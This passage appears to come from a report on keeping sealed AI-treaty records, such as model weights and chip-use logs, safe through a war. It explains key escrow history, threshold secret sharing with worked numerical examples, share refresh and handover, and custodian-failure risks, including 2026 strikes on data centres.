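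Clipper had failed by then for more ordinary reasons. AT&T's phone device was the only full product built around it, and the chip was defunct by 1996, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. The government kept promoting escrow under the name "key recovery", but by the end of the decade it had given up and relaxed the export rules that had been its main leverage. The NSA published Skipjack in June 1998. Blaze thinks escrow would have failed even without the flaw he found in the access field, because a growing database of keys was such an attractive target and the chip made people pay for something that software could do at almost no cost.

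### Attempts to find better holders

In the early 1990s, the MIT cryptographer Silvio Micali proposed an alternative called "fair cryptosystems." Users generate their own keys and divide them among several trustees, who can each check that their piece is genuine, so no government workstation ever has all the keys. This removes the weakness of the programming room, but it doesn't settle who the trustees should be.

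*Practical solutions to key escrow and regulatory aspects* (Jefferies, Mitchell and Walker, 1996), a paper from Royal Holloway, University of London, addresses the international problem. Suppose Alice and Bob live in different countries, each with a licensed key holder. The two holders share a secret, and each can compute Bob's private number, b, from that secret and Bob's name. Alice has her own private number, a, which her holder also knows. Two other numbers, g and p, are public. Alice and Bob then use the Diffie-Hellman method, in which Alice publishes the remainder when g^a is divided by p, Bob's public value is the remainder for g^b, and their shared key is the remainder for g^(ab).

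With g = 5, p = 23, a = 6 and b = 15, Alice's public value is 8 and Bob's is 19. Alice raises 19 to the 6th power, Bob raises 8 to the 15th, and both get a remainder of 2 after dividing by 23. Real values of p run to hundreds of digits, which makes it impractical to work out a or b from the public values. Anyone who knows either private number can compute the key in the same way, so police in Alice's country can go to her holder and police in Bob's country to his, and neither police force has to tell the other.

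That arrangement was sensible for two friendly police forces but would be dangerous in a treaty between rivals. Either holder can unlock the messages alone, and the two are in different countries, so in a war each side could unlock them by seizing only the holder on its own territory. Jefferies and colleagues also describe a version that divides each user's key among several holders, all of whom would have to cooperate and be within reach of the same national authority.

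GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, adapted the protocol for government email. In *The GCHQ Protocol and Its Problems*, Anderson and Roe (1997) objected that each pair of departments would depend on a single master key, and that anyone who stole it could read all the messages between them. They knew of banks and satellite television companies that had to reissue millions of cards after losing keys they had thought safe. A leaked user key would also be hard to replace. The system computed each key from the user's name, so the user would have to change their name unless the department replaced the master key and reissued everybody's keys. Anderson and Roe thought Clipper's use of two agencies in different departments was better than GCHQ's use of single custodians. GCHQ replied that it knew such keys needed protection and that there were several ways to protect them.

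Anderson and Roe also warned against letting people who can read messages produce signatures as well. If a police officer can forge someone's cheques without leaving a trace, the cheques are no longer evidence. Custodians of a sealed record may hold shares of the key that opens it, but for the same reason none of them should hold the key the depositor uses to sign it.

Blaze went furthest and proposed having no official holders at all. *Key Escrow without Escrow Agents* (1996), a draft of the paper he published as *Oblivious key escrow* (1996), describes a scheme that divides a key into 5,000 shares, any 500 of which are enough to recover it. The owner sends the shares to computers chosen at random across the internet, then destroys the list of recipients. Because nobody knows who the holders are, nobody can quietly pressure them, and anyone who wants to recover the key has to broadcast a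 request to the whole network. Each share comes with instructions, such as to wait a week so that the owner can object.

The scheme would survive the loss of 90% of the shares, which makes it attractive for wartime. But a state that ran a tenth of the computers would receive about 500 shares on average, roughly enough to open the archive by itself. A state that wanted to block the opening would need more than nine-tenths of the shares. Blaze suggests requiring shares from several countries or kinds of institution, which would make such an attack harder. He also foresaw that a public appeal might persuade enough holders to ignore their instructions, and called this "angry mob cryptanalysis". During a war, a government could appeal on television for an enemy's AI records. Blaze did not propose the scheme "in complete seriousness" as a general solution.

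### Phone calls and a treaty archive

A sealed AI archive differs from Clipper in ways that mostly help it.

| | Clipper | Archive in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| What the key opens | Any call made with one chip | One fixed file |
| Openings | As many as investigators request | One |
| Time allowed | Two hours | Weeks or months |
| Does the owner know? | No | Yes |
| Holders | Two agencies of one government | Seven custodians |
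| Holders needed | Both | Any four |

The complaints about scale and speed apply much less to sealed records. Seven custodians opening one file after a war can meet in person, check each other's credentials and take a month to do it. They can keep their shares in bank vaults, as Abelson and colleagues recommend a safe deposit box for an organisation's backup keys. Abelson and colleagues also accept that key recovery can make sense for stored data that nobody could reproduce, and they list secret sharing as one way to do it. They consider the owner's vigilance the first defence against misuse. A depositor that is told of every request can keep watch in this way, which a Clipper user could not do.

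Consent also helps, though it may not last. A phone buyer could refuse Clipper by buying something else, whereas a depositor agrees to the escrow when it signs the treaty. But the depositor may regret that decision once a war has started, when the custodians will already hold its key.

The objection to the holders is more serious for a wartime archive. American phone users and the FBI disagreed about privacy, but they lived under the same courts, which could punish an official who abused the system. Two states at war have no such court. A stolen Clipper key also exposed only the calls made with one chip, while the key to the archive would give an enemy fifty sets of model weights, which would justify a far more expensive attack on the custodians. Having seven custodians would do little good if four relied on the same belligerent for their defence, since that state could pressure all four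 at once.

Key holders can also become less reliable over time. Abelson and colleagues warned that a company holding keys might relax its security over the years, go bankrupt or sell itself to a competitor, and would still be able to decrypt its customers' data. Similarly, a government that is neutral when the parties seal the archive may have joined an alliance by the time they want to open it, so the parties need a way to replace it as custodian and make its old share of the key useless.

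## How does threshold secret sharing divide a key among several custodians?

If the archive's key were split with XOR, all seven custodians would have to produce their shares, so a fire could make the archive permanently unreadable by destroying one share. In 1979, Adi Shamir and G. R. Blakley each published a threshold scheme that avoids this problem.

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* starts with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but any five cannot. Padlocks work if every possible group of five lacks the key to at least one lock. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. The four-of-seven archive would need 35 locks and 20 keys per custodian, but a seven-of-thirteen arrangement would need 1,716 locks. With Shamir's method, each custodian holds a single number about as long as the key being divided.

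### A key hidden on a curve

Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and four determine a cubic curve. In Shamir's method, the depositor's computer picks a random curve that crosses the vertical axis at the key, and gives each custodian one other point on it. For a threshold of k, the curve is a polynomial of degree k − 1:

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

The key is a₀, the constant term of a polynomial f whose other coefficients are random. Custodian 1 receives f(1), custodian 2 receives f(2), and so on. Nobody receives f(0), which is the key.

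Suppose the key is 42, there are five custodians, and any three should be able to recover it. The computer picks 17 and 5 at random, so the curve is f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x². The arithmetic is modulo 97, which means dividing each result by 97 and keeping the remainder. For custodian 3, the formula gives 42 + 51 + 45 = 138, which leaves a remainder of 41.

| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
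| Share | 64 | 96 | 41 | 93 | 58 |

When custodians 1, 3 and 5 meet, they multiply each share by a weight and add up the results. The weights depend only on which custodians are present. Custodian 1's weight is (3 × 5) / ((3 − 1) × (5 − 1)), or 15/8. Dividing by 8 modulo 97 is the same as multiplying by 85, because 8 × 85 = 680, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The weight is therefore 15 × 85 = 1,275, or 14 modulo 97. The other two weights, calculated the same way, are 23 and 61.

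14 × 64 + 23 × 41 + 61 × 58 = 5,377 = 55 × 97 + 42

The remainder is the key. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 would use the weights 3, −3 and 1, and would also get 42.

If only custodians 1 and 3 meet, they know that the curve passes through 64 and 41 at their two positions. For every possible key, exactly one curve does so. Four of the 97 are:

| Possible key | Curve that fits both shares | What custodian 5's share would be |
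|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73x + 88x² | 43 |
| 10 | 10 + 92x + 59x² | 5 |
| 42 | 42 + 17x + 5x² | 58 |
| 96 | 96 + 42x + 23x² | 8 |

The computer chose the coefficients at random, so each of these curves was equally likely. A faster computer wouldn't help the two custodians, because they can already list all 97 curves and still have no reason to prefer one. If the computer had used ordinary arithmetic with positive coefficients instead of taking remainders, custodian 1's share of 64 would be the key plus two positive numbers, so the custodian would know that the key was below 64.

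For the archive's 256-bit key, the computer would use a prime number slightly larger than 2²⁵⁶ instead of 97. A threshold of four needs a cubic curve with three random coefficients, and each of the seven shares is about 32 bytes long.

This guarantee covers only the shares, not the ciphertext. An attacker with unlimited computing power could ignore the custodians and try every key on a stolen copy of the archive. The depositor could prevent that by applying Shamir's method to the whole archive, but each custodian would then hold a 100 TB share. Drives for all seven would be affordable, at about $31,500 using Baker and colleagues' price. Moving that much data whenever the shares had to change would be much harder, so dividing only the key is more practical as long as the parties trust the cipher.

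In Blakley's scheme with a threshold of three, the secret is a point in three-dimensional space, and each custodian gets a plane that passes through it. Three custodians can find the point where their planes meet, but two can only narrow it down to a line. Shamir called Blakley's scheme somewhat less efficient than his own, and the methods described below mostly build on polynomials.

Shamir thought threshold schemes were ideal for groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", which describes the parties to an AI treaty well. But his scheme relies on whoever deals out the shares being honest, and the parties can't assume that.

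### Checking the shares

A depositor that wanted the escrow to fail could send custodian 5 the number 59 instead of 58. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 would still recover 42, but custodians 1, 3 and 5 would get 6. Nobody would notice until the opening, and then the depositor could blame custodian 5. Alon, Galil and Yung (1995), in *Efficient Dynamic-Resharing "Verifiable Secret Sharing" Against Mobile Adversary*, wrote that a check against this is crucial for key escrow. Trustees must be able to open the secret when a court orders it, so they need to be able to reject a bad set of shares at the start.

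In 1987 Feldman, in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, supplied such a check. The depositor publishes a disguised version of each coefficient, made by using the coefficient as an exponent. In the small example, it could raise 16 to the powers 42, 17 and 5 and publish the remainders after dividing by 389, which are 25, 370 and 221. (The prime 389 works because 388 is a multiple of 97.) Custodian i then tests whether

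16^share = 25 × 370^i × 221^(i²), modulo 389.

For custodian 1, both sides equal 55. If the depositor had sent 65 instead of 64, the left side would have been 102. The test works because multiplying powers of 16 adds their exponents, so the right side evaluates the polynomial in the exponent without revealing its coefficients. With primes hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer cannot practically work backwards from the published values to the coefficients, just as it cannot work backwards in the Diffie-Hellman method.

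Feldman's check weakens the original guarantee, because one of the published values is 16 raised to the key. Someone with unlimited computing power could now find the key without any shares. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), note that the value also reveals partial information about the key, such as its last bit, unless the depositor first encodes the key in a longer number.

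Pedersen, in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (1991), restored the guarantee. The depositor mixes a second random number into each published value, so the values fit every possible key equally well, and each custodian holds two numbers instead of one. However, a depositor with enough computing power could deal false shares that pass the test. This is a good tradeoff for a record that has to stay sealed for decades, because the depositor would have to cheat with the computers available at sealing, while the secret has to withstand whatever computers exist later.

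Each custodian can run Feldman's or Pedersen's check on its own share alone, but the verifier has to trust the custodians to report the result truthfully. A custodian that wanted to block the opening could also claim years later that the depositor had sent it a useless share. Publicly verifiable sharing addresses both problems. The depositor encrypts each share so that only the intended custodian can read it, publishes all the encrypted shares, and adds a proof that the shares lie on one curve. Anyone, including the verifier, can check the proof. But the encrypted shares remain public, and someone who breaks the encryption in twenty years can read all seven. Parties worried about this could show the encrypted shares only to the verifier and the custodians.

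Chen and Lindell (2024), in *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, prove that a variant of Feldman's scheme is secure even if most participants cheat, and give a publicly verifiable version.

These checks show that any four custodians will rebuild the same number, but not that this number decrypts the 100 TB archive. A depositor could split one key correctly and encrypt the archive with another. The checks also do not show that the record is true.

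### Opening one file without assembling the key

Custodians who rebuild a key on one computer recreate the weak point of Clipper's programming room, because whoever controls that computer can keep the key and open everything encrypted under it. Threshold decryption avoids this by having several parties together carry out the calculation that normally needs the key, without combining the key in any single place (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*).

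The depositor locks each file with a public key, which anyone may know. In the small example, the private key is 42 and the public key is 25, the remainder when 16⁴² is divided by 389. To seal one checkpoint, the depositor picks a random number, say 3. It divides 16³ by 389 and stores the remainder, 206, next to the file. It then divides 25³ by 389 and encrypts the file with the remainder, 65.

Someone who knew the private key could raise 206 to the power 42 and get 65. Custodians 1, 3 and 5 can get there without it. Each raises 206 to the power of its own share, which gives 272, 327 and 81. They then combine these results, using the earlier weights as exponents:

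272¹⁴ × 327²³ × 81⁶¹ = 65, modulo 389

The number 42 never appears on anyone's computer, and 65 opens only this checkpoint. Pedersen (1992) showed in *Distributed Provers and Verifiable Secret Sharing Based on the Discrete Logarithm Problem* that custodians can use a shared key in this way without revealing their parts of it, so they can use the key again.

If the archive contains fifty sets of weights, the custodians could open one disputed set and leave the other forty-nine sealed. The depositor could also seal a new chip-use log every day with the same public key, without calling the custodians together.

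Threshold decryption also lets inspectors check that the custodians' key fits the archive. When they pick a checkpoint to examine at sealing, the depositor tells them the random number 3. They confirm that it produces both 206 and 65, and that 65 opens the file, which shows that the custodians could have opened it too. For the checkpoints they did not pick, they still have to rely on the odds that the sample would have caught a mismatch.

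Decrypting without ever assembling the key is worth the added complexity only if the custodians might open the archive in parts, or if several depositors use one key. If the custodians will open everything once, for a verifier entitled to read all of it, assembling the key at that point adds little risk, and an ordinary encryption key divided with Shamir's method would be simpler.

### Creating a key that nobody knows

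If two rival states seal their records under the same custodians' key, neither state may know the private key, because it could then read the other's files. The custodians can create the key themselves by a method that some election authorities already use for encrypted votes. *REACTIVE* (Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, 2024) describes this method. Each custodian picks its own random polynomial, deals shares of it to all the others, and publishes the values that Feldman's scheme requires. Each custodian then adds up the shares it has received. The private key is the sum of all the polynomials' constant terms, which nobody ever calculates, but anyone can compute the public key from the published values.

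A dishonest trustee can exploit this by waiting for the others to publish first. It picks a private key for the whole group, then publishes whatever value makes the group's public key match. Benaloh and colleagues work through a case with three trustees, where decryption should require all three. Two of them cheat, faking the remaining numbers so that the honest trustee's checks all pass. The cheaters can then decrypt everything without the honest trustee.

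The attack works whenever the number of honest custodians is below the threshold. In the running example, it would take at least four dishonest custodians, who could open the archive anyway. But if the parties raised the threshold to five of seven to make the archive safer, three dishonest custodians would be enough. The parties can prevent the attack by requiring each custodian to prove that it knows the secret numbers behind its published values, or to commit to those values before seeing anyone else's.

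Problems with the custodians themselves may be harder to fix. Benaloh and colleagues report that election trustees rarely understand their role well, usually all run the same software, and press the buttons they are told to press. Seven custodians that ran one program from one supplier would offer little protection against that supplier. Governments could afford to write their own programs, but this takes more work for a threshold scheme than for one that needs every trustee for decryption. The simplest way to create a joint key, which needs every trustee, takes about a dozen lines of code that an expert can read during the ceremony. A threshold version needs several rounds of secret messages and much longer code.

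### Replacing the shares but keeping the key

A thief who steals one share a year from a four-of-seven archive has the key after four years. To stop this, Shamir suggested changing the shares regularly without changing the key. The custodians add a second random curve whose constant term is zero, such as 30x + 11x² in the small example.

| Custodian | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
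| 1 | 64 | 41 | 8 |
| 2 | 96 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 41 | 92 | 36 |
| 4 | 93 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 58 | 37 | 95 |

The new curve is 42 + 47x + 16x². With their new shares, custodians 1, 3 and 5 calculate 14 × 8 + 23 × 36 + 61 × 95 = 6,735, which again leaves a remainder of 42. A thief who stole the old shares of custodians 1 and 3, and later the new share of custodian 5, would get 68 instead of 42.

Herzberg and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure that needs no central dealer. Each custodian picks a curve with a zero constant term and secretly sends every other custodian a different point on it. Each custodian adds the points it receives to its old share, then erases the old share and the points. No single custodian chooses the sum of the curves, so none knows how the others' shares have changed.

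The messages have to stay secret too. A spy who had stolen the old share 64 and learned that custodian 1 had added 41 would know that the new share was 8.

A dishonest custodian could ruin the archive by adding a curve whose constant term isn't zero. Adding 1 + 30x + 11x², for example, would change the key to 43. In Herzberg and colleagues' scheme, the custodians run Feldman's check on every curve and leave out any that fails. If one custodian accuses another of sending a bad point, the accused can reveal the disputed point so everyone can check it.

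Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years. If its holders refresh their shares every week, an attacker has one week instead of five years to break into enough places. A custodian that is compromised during a refresh counts as compromised both before and after it. The procedure also requires that fewer than half of the custodians be compromised at any one time, or at most three of seven.

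Refreshing the shares can't help once an attacker has collected four from the same period, because the attacker then has the key, and refreshing doesn't change it.

The same paper shows how to restore a custodian's lost share, which could matter after an air raid. If the surviving custodians sent that custodian their actual shares, it could rebuild the key, so they first disguise the shares by adding a random curve that is zero at its position. The custodian can then use the disguised shares to calculate its lost share, but not the key. Before helping, the others should check that the request comes from the custodian and not from soldiers who have taken over its office.

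### Handing over to new custodians

When a neutral government joins an alliance, the other custodians can transfer the key to a different group. Each holder, whether leaving or staying, treats its own share as a secret and splits it among the new group's members. Each new member combines the pieces it receives, with the same weights that would be used to open the records.

Suppose custodians 1, 3 and 5, whose refreshed shares are 8, 36 and 95, hand over to a new group in which any two members can recover the key. They pick the random lines 8 + 10x, 36 + 4x and 95 + 20x. The first new custodian receives the values at x = 1, which are 18, 40 and 18 modulo 97. It calculates 14 × 18 + 23 × 40 + 61 × 18 = 2,270, which is 39 modulo 97, and keeps 39 as its new share. The second new custodian gets a share of 36 in the same way, using the values at x = 2. These two custodians have weights of 2 and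 −1, so they recover the key by calculating 2 × 39 − 36 = 42.

The custodian that has joined an alliance doesn't have to take part in the handover. In the running example, any four of the other six can carry it out, so a government can't remain a custodian by refusing to cooperate.

But one of the four might pass on a false share. Wong and Wing (2001), in *Verifiable Secret Redistribution*, added Feldman's check to an earlier handover method by Desmedt and Jajodia. They found that the new holders must check both that the pieces they receive fit together and that each number being divided agrees with the values published at the previous sharing. The first check alone would miss a custodian who divided a wrong number consistently. The published values therefore have to be preserved along with the archive.

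The depositor could run a refresh or a handover itself if it still has the key. Alon and colleagues designed a scheme of this kind, in which the trustees detect a cheating dealer and keep their old shares. This would be convenient in peacetime, but during a war the depositor may not want the archive to survive, so the custodians need a method that works without the depositor.

### Refreshing shares during a war

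A refresh among seven custodians requires 42 secret messages, each carrying a 32-byte number. Even with the check values and signatures, the total would probably stay within tens of kilobytes. A diplomatic courier could carry all of it on a memory card, so the custodians could still refresh their shares if cables were cut, although a round might take weeks.

Timing and agreement are the harder requirements. Herzberg and colleagues assume that the custodians share a common clock and that any message to the group reaches every custodian instantly. Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, in *APSS* (2005), developed a refresh procedure without these timing assumptions, so it can withstand some attacks that delay messages or slow down the custodians' computers, as long as the messages eventually arrive. Such methods generally tolerate fewer compromised participants, usually under a third, which for seven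 custodians means two instead of three.

An interrupted refresh could destroy the key. Suppose one of the seven shares has already burned, and the connection fails after three of the six remaining custodians have switched to new shares and erased their old ones. Three custodians then hold new shares and three hold old ones, so neither group has the four needed to recover the key. Custodians should keep their old shares until all the others, or at least enough of them, confirm that they have new ones. If confirmation is unlikely to get through, postponing the refresh is probably safer.

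Refreshing shares doesn't protect the key if custodians keep the old ones too long. Any four shares from the same period can reconstruct the key, no matter how many times the custodians have refreshed theirs since. Shamir pointed out that deleting a departing executive's piece means making it inaccessible even to that executive. The same applies to a government that stops being a custodian.

Nobody can prove that they have erased a number, because copying it leaves no trace on the original. Keeping spare copies in case of fire makes erasure harder. A custodian that kept four copies of its share, as each Clipper agency did with its components, would have to find and destroy all four after every refresh. Automatic computer backups could preserve others without its knowledge. However, not every custodian has to succeed. If at least four of the seven erase every copy of their old shares, at most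 three shares from that period survive, which is too few to reconstruct the key.

### Standards and recent schemes

Even experts have made mistakes designing these procedures. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel found attacks on existing refresh schemes and published repairs in 2007, twelve years after Herzberg and colleagues' paper. The parties to a treaty would do better to adopt a scheme that many outsiders have examined, and NIST has begun to organise such examinations.

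In January 2026 Brandão and Peralta published NIST's call for threshold schemes. Teams submit a specification, open-source code and test results for the public to examine. Threshold decryption is one of the main categories, while verifiable sharing and resharing are supporting tools. Teams must prove that each threshold scheme protects critical properties, such as the key's secrecy, even when some participants actively cheat. They must also discuss how their scheme would recover from an attacker that compromises participants one after another, but they don't have to build the recovery procedure. This is a drawback for a sealed archive, which depends on regular refreshes more than most other uses do.

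NIST's call is meant to collect reference material, and any standard would come later. NIST received 60 outlines of planned submissions in three rounds and held the last presentations in October 2026. It classifies 40 of them as involving digital signatures and only seven as involving public-key encryption. PiVer is an outline for verifiable sharing, while Amber, Adamas and THQC cover threshold encryption or decryption. NIST originally set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for complete submissions, but later said it would confirm the dates only after the last presentations. States that signed a treaty now would have no NIST standard for threshold decryption to cite.

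Quantum computers are another reason to wait for better schemes, at least for threshold decryption. A large enough quantum computer could derive the private key from the public key in the small example's method, however long the numbers were. Whoever ran it could then open every copy of the archive without any custodian's help. Brandão and Peralta note that NIST plans to stop allowing its quantum-vulnerable encryption and signature standards by 2035, which is within the lifetime of a record sealed today. They would still permit a combination of an old and a new method that stays secure as long as either one does.

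Amber and Adamas avoid the problem by using lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Some calculations on these grids are thought to be hard even for quantum computers. Pilvi, by Cini, Lai and Woo, is another lattice scheme. Its abstract, posted by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR 2025), gives settings for up to 32 participants. Each encrypted message takes up 14 to 58 kilobytes, and each participant's contribution to decrypting it takes up 1 to 4 kilobytes. If the depositor used such a scheme to encrypt a separate key for each of the archive's fifty checkpoints, the encrypted keys would add at most 3 megabytes to the 100 TB.

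Shoup (2025) presents a deliberately simple way to encrypt Shamir shares so that others can check them, for use when creating a joint key or handing it to a new group. The method is slower than the best alternatives, but Shoup expects it to perform acceptably for up to about 13 participants who use it only occasionally. Seven custodians who refresh their shares every few months are well within that range.

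## How many custodians are needed for the records to survive a war?

In autumn 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the academic society for cryptographers, held an online election for directors and officers. The voting software, Helios, encrypted the votes with a key divided among three trustees, who all had to supply their parts to decrypt the result. When voting closed on 16 November, two trustees supplied theirs, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his. Nobody could decrypt the result, so the association cancelled the election and ran it again, as Turner reported in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*.

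Yung knew the subject well, having written a 1995 paper with Alon and Galil on refreshing the shares of an escrowed key. The IACR had required all three trustees to take part in decrypting the votes, so that no two could collude to read them. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers thought collusion was a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

For the rerun, the IACR lowered the threshold to two of three and promised its trustees clearer written procedures. But two trustees can now collude to read the votes, as readers objected in the comments under Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). One commenter proposed a threshold of three of five, so that no two trustees could read the votes and the election would still work if two lost their keys.

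### The odds of losing the key or opening the archive early

When any k of n custodians can open an archive, an enemy needs k key shares to read it early, and losing n − k + 1 shares makes it permanently unreadable. If any four of seven custodians can open it, both numbers are four. With the same number of custodians, a higher threshold makes the archive harder to open early but easier to lose permanently.

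Suppose that, between sealing and opening, each custodian has a 20% chance of losing its share and a 10% chance of being compromised, meaning an enemy gets a copy. These figures are invented, because nobody has good data on how often custodians fail in wars. Suppose also that what happens to one custodian doesn't affect the others.

The chance that four particular custodians lose their shares while the other three keep theirs is 0.2⁴ × 0.8³, or 0.08%. There are 35 ways to pick four custodians from seven, so the chance that exactly four lose their shares is 2.9%. Adding the chances that five, six or all seven do brings the total to 3.3%. In general, if q is each custodian's chance of loss and p its chance of compromise:

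Permanent loss = sum of C(n, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from n − k + 1 to n

Early opening = sum of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j custodians from n. For seven custodians, the formulas give:

| Threshold | Shares an enemy must destroy | Permanent loss | Early opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.001% | 52% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.04% | 15% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.47% | 2.6% |
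| 4 | 4 | 3.3% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 3 | 14.8% | 0.018% |
| 6 | 2 | 42% | 0.0006% |
| 7 | 1 | 79% | 0.00001% |

The best threshold depends on how much worse the parties consider early opening than loss. Raising the threshold from three to four increases the risk of loss by 2.9 percentage points and reduces the risk of early opening by 2.3 points, so it is worthwhile if early opening is at least 1.25 times as bad as loss. Raising it from four to five increases the risk of loss by another 11.5 points and reduces the risk of early opening by only a quarter of a point, so early opening would have to be about 45 times as bad. On these figures, four is the right threshold for anyone who puts the ratio between 1.25 and 45. A depositor that expects its enemy to run the stolen models might well put it above 45 and ask for a threshold of five.

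The results are also sensitive to the guessed chance of loss. If it were 30% for each custodian instead of 20%, the four-of-seven archive would have a 12.6% chance of being lost.

Adding custodians can reduce both risks at once:

| Arrangement | Permanent loss | Early opening |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 (Clipper) | 36% | 1% |
| 3 of 3 (IACR, first election) | 49% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 (IACR, rerun) | 10.4% | 2.8% |
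| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 0.27% |
| 7 of 13 | 0.7% | 0.01% |

The commenter's three-of-five proposal can lose two custodians, one more than the IACR's two-of-three scheme, and it would also take one more custodian colluding to break the seal. Clipper compares poorly with any of the larger groups because it needed both of its two holders, although the agencies reduced the risk of loss by keeping four copies of each component at two sites.

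Treaty custodians could copy that precaution. If a custodian keeps its share at two sites, each with a 20% chance of destruction, its chance of losing the share falls to 4%. But a thief can then try either site, so the chance of compromise rises from 10% to 19%. If four of seven shares are needed to open the records, the chance of permanent loss drops to 0.008% and the chance of early opening rises to 2.8%. The parties could then raise the threshold to six, which would make the chance of loss 2.9% and the chance of early opening 0.03%. Both are lower than the original 3.3% and 0.27% for one site per custodian and a threshold of four. However, a second copy does not help if a custodian refuses to use its share, and with a threshold of six, two refusals would block the opening.

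### Custodians that fall together

These calculations assume that custodians fail independently, which is unrealistic in a war. Suppose three of the seven depend on the same ally for defence, and there is a 10% chance that an enemy compromises all three together. At a threshold of four, the enemy then needs only one more share, and its chance of getting at least one from the other four custodians is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The risk of early opening is therefore about 3.4%, nearly thirteen times the 0.27% for independent custodians. If there is also a 20% chance that the same three custodians lose their shares together, the risk of permanent loss rises from 3.3% to 11.9%.

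The parties would do better to keep only one of those three custodians, which would leave five independent ones. With a three-of-five threshold, the risk of loss would fall by half, to 5.8%, and the risk of early opening by three-quarters, to 0.86%.

For the same reason, a large group can be worse than a small one if its custodians are less independent. With thirteen custodians and a threshold of seven, the risk of early opening is 0.01% if all are independent. If seven of the thirteen are compromised together 10% of the time, the risk rises to 10%, the same as if one custodian held the whole key.

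Custodians who are not allies can still be compromised together if they run the same software. Benaloh and colleagues found that election trustees usually all do. If a flaw in that software had a 1% chance of exposing all seven shares, the risk of early opening would rise to about 1.3%, and no threshold could bring it below 1%.

Engineers can misjudge whether sites will fail independently, even when they have designed them to. Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, separate sites built so that one failure should not take out several. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones directly struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attack took two of the UAE region's three zones offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone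 strikes hit three AWS data centers*. In April a second Bahrain zone failed and took the whole region down, as Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. AWS has not published how much data was lost or how many customers lost it. Most of those customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

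A custodian that kept three copies of the archive in three Bahrain zones would have lost them all, but one more copy on another continent would have saved the record. Bahrain and the UAE had not joined the attack on Iran, but both host American bases. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck Amazon because it supported the US military. A custodian can therefore become a target through its choice of storage company.

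Russia's largest internet company, Yandex, gained little protection from spreading its data centres across one country. Ukrainian drones struck its data centres in the Ryazan, Kaluga and Vladimir regions on 8, 9 and 11 October 2026, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. Those were three of the company's six. Two stopped working and the third lost several modules, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). If a single country held all seven of the archive's shares, an enemy with the same reach could destroy three within four days and would need to destroy only one more to make the records unrecoverable.

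### Destroying the evidence on purpose

The odds so far are for accidental loss, but a belligerent may want to destroy the record. A depositor that broke the limits would benefit from its destruction. So would an enemy that started the war over claims that the depositor cheated and now fears that the record will disprove them.

Either side could make the running example's archive unreadable by destroying four key shares or every usable copy of the ciphertext, and it would choose whichever was easier. If only two copies of the ciphertext exist, two strikes are enough, however many custodians share the key. The ciphertext should therefore be able to survive the loss of at least three sites, as the key can.

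Shares are harder to find and attack than ciphertext in a data centre, because a custodian can write its share on paper and put it in any safe in the country. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* points out that data centres are large, immobile and mostly above ground, so they are hard to hide or defend. In October 2026, Iran's security chief warned that data centres in the Gulf and the undersea cables that serve them would be targets if fighting resumed.

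There is little sign that anyone has bombed a data centre to destroy evidence. Ukraine described its strikes on Yandex as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. The founder of MiroHost, a hosting company whose Kyiv site was destroyed, thought Russia wanted to disrupt businesses and spread panic. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) lists eight data centres in Kyiv that Russian attacks damaged or destroyed. But if Russia had hit one of them to destroy a sealed archive, that would have been very hard to prove.

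Drones can already reach government records far behind the front. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit a Russian finance ministry data centre more than 600 miles from the fighting. It was reportedly one of two main sites for the tax service's data (Tom's Hardware, *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center*). With only two sites, one successful strike leaves a single copy in a location the enemy knows.

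Hiding the storage sites would help. After the October strikes, Yandex opened cloud zones whose locations it keeps secret, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. A treaty archive could do the same, but the depositor must not know every location, since it may be the party that wants the archive destroyed. Each custodian could choose its own storage site and tell nobody. The verifier could still check that the ciphertext existed. It would ask the custodian to hash a randomly chosen part of the ciphertext with a fresh random number, then compare the answer with one computed from another copy.

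### Spreading the ciphertext over seven sites

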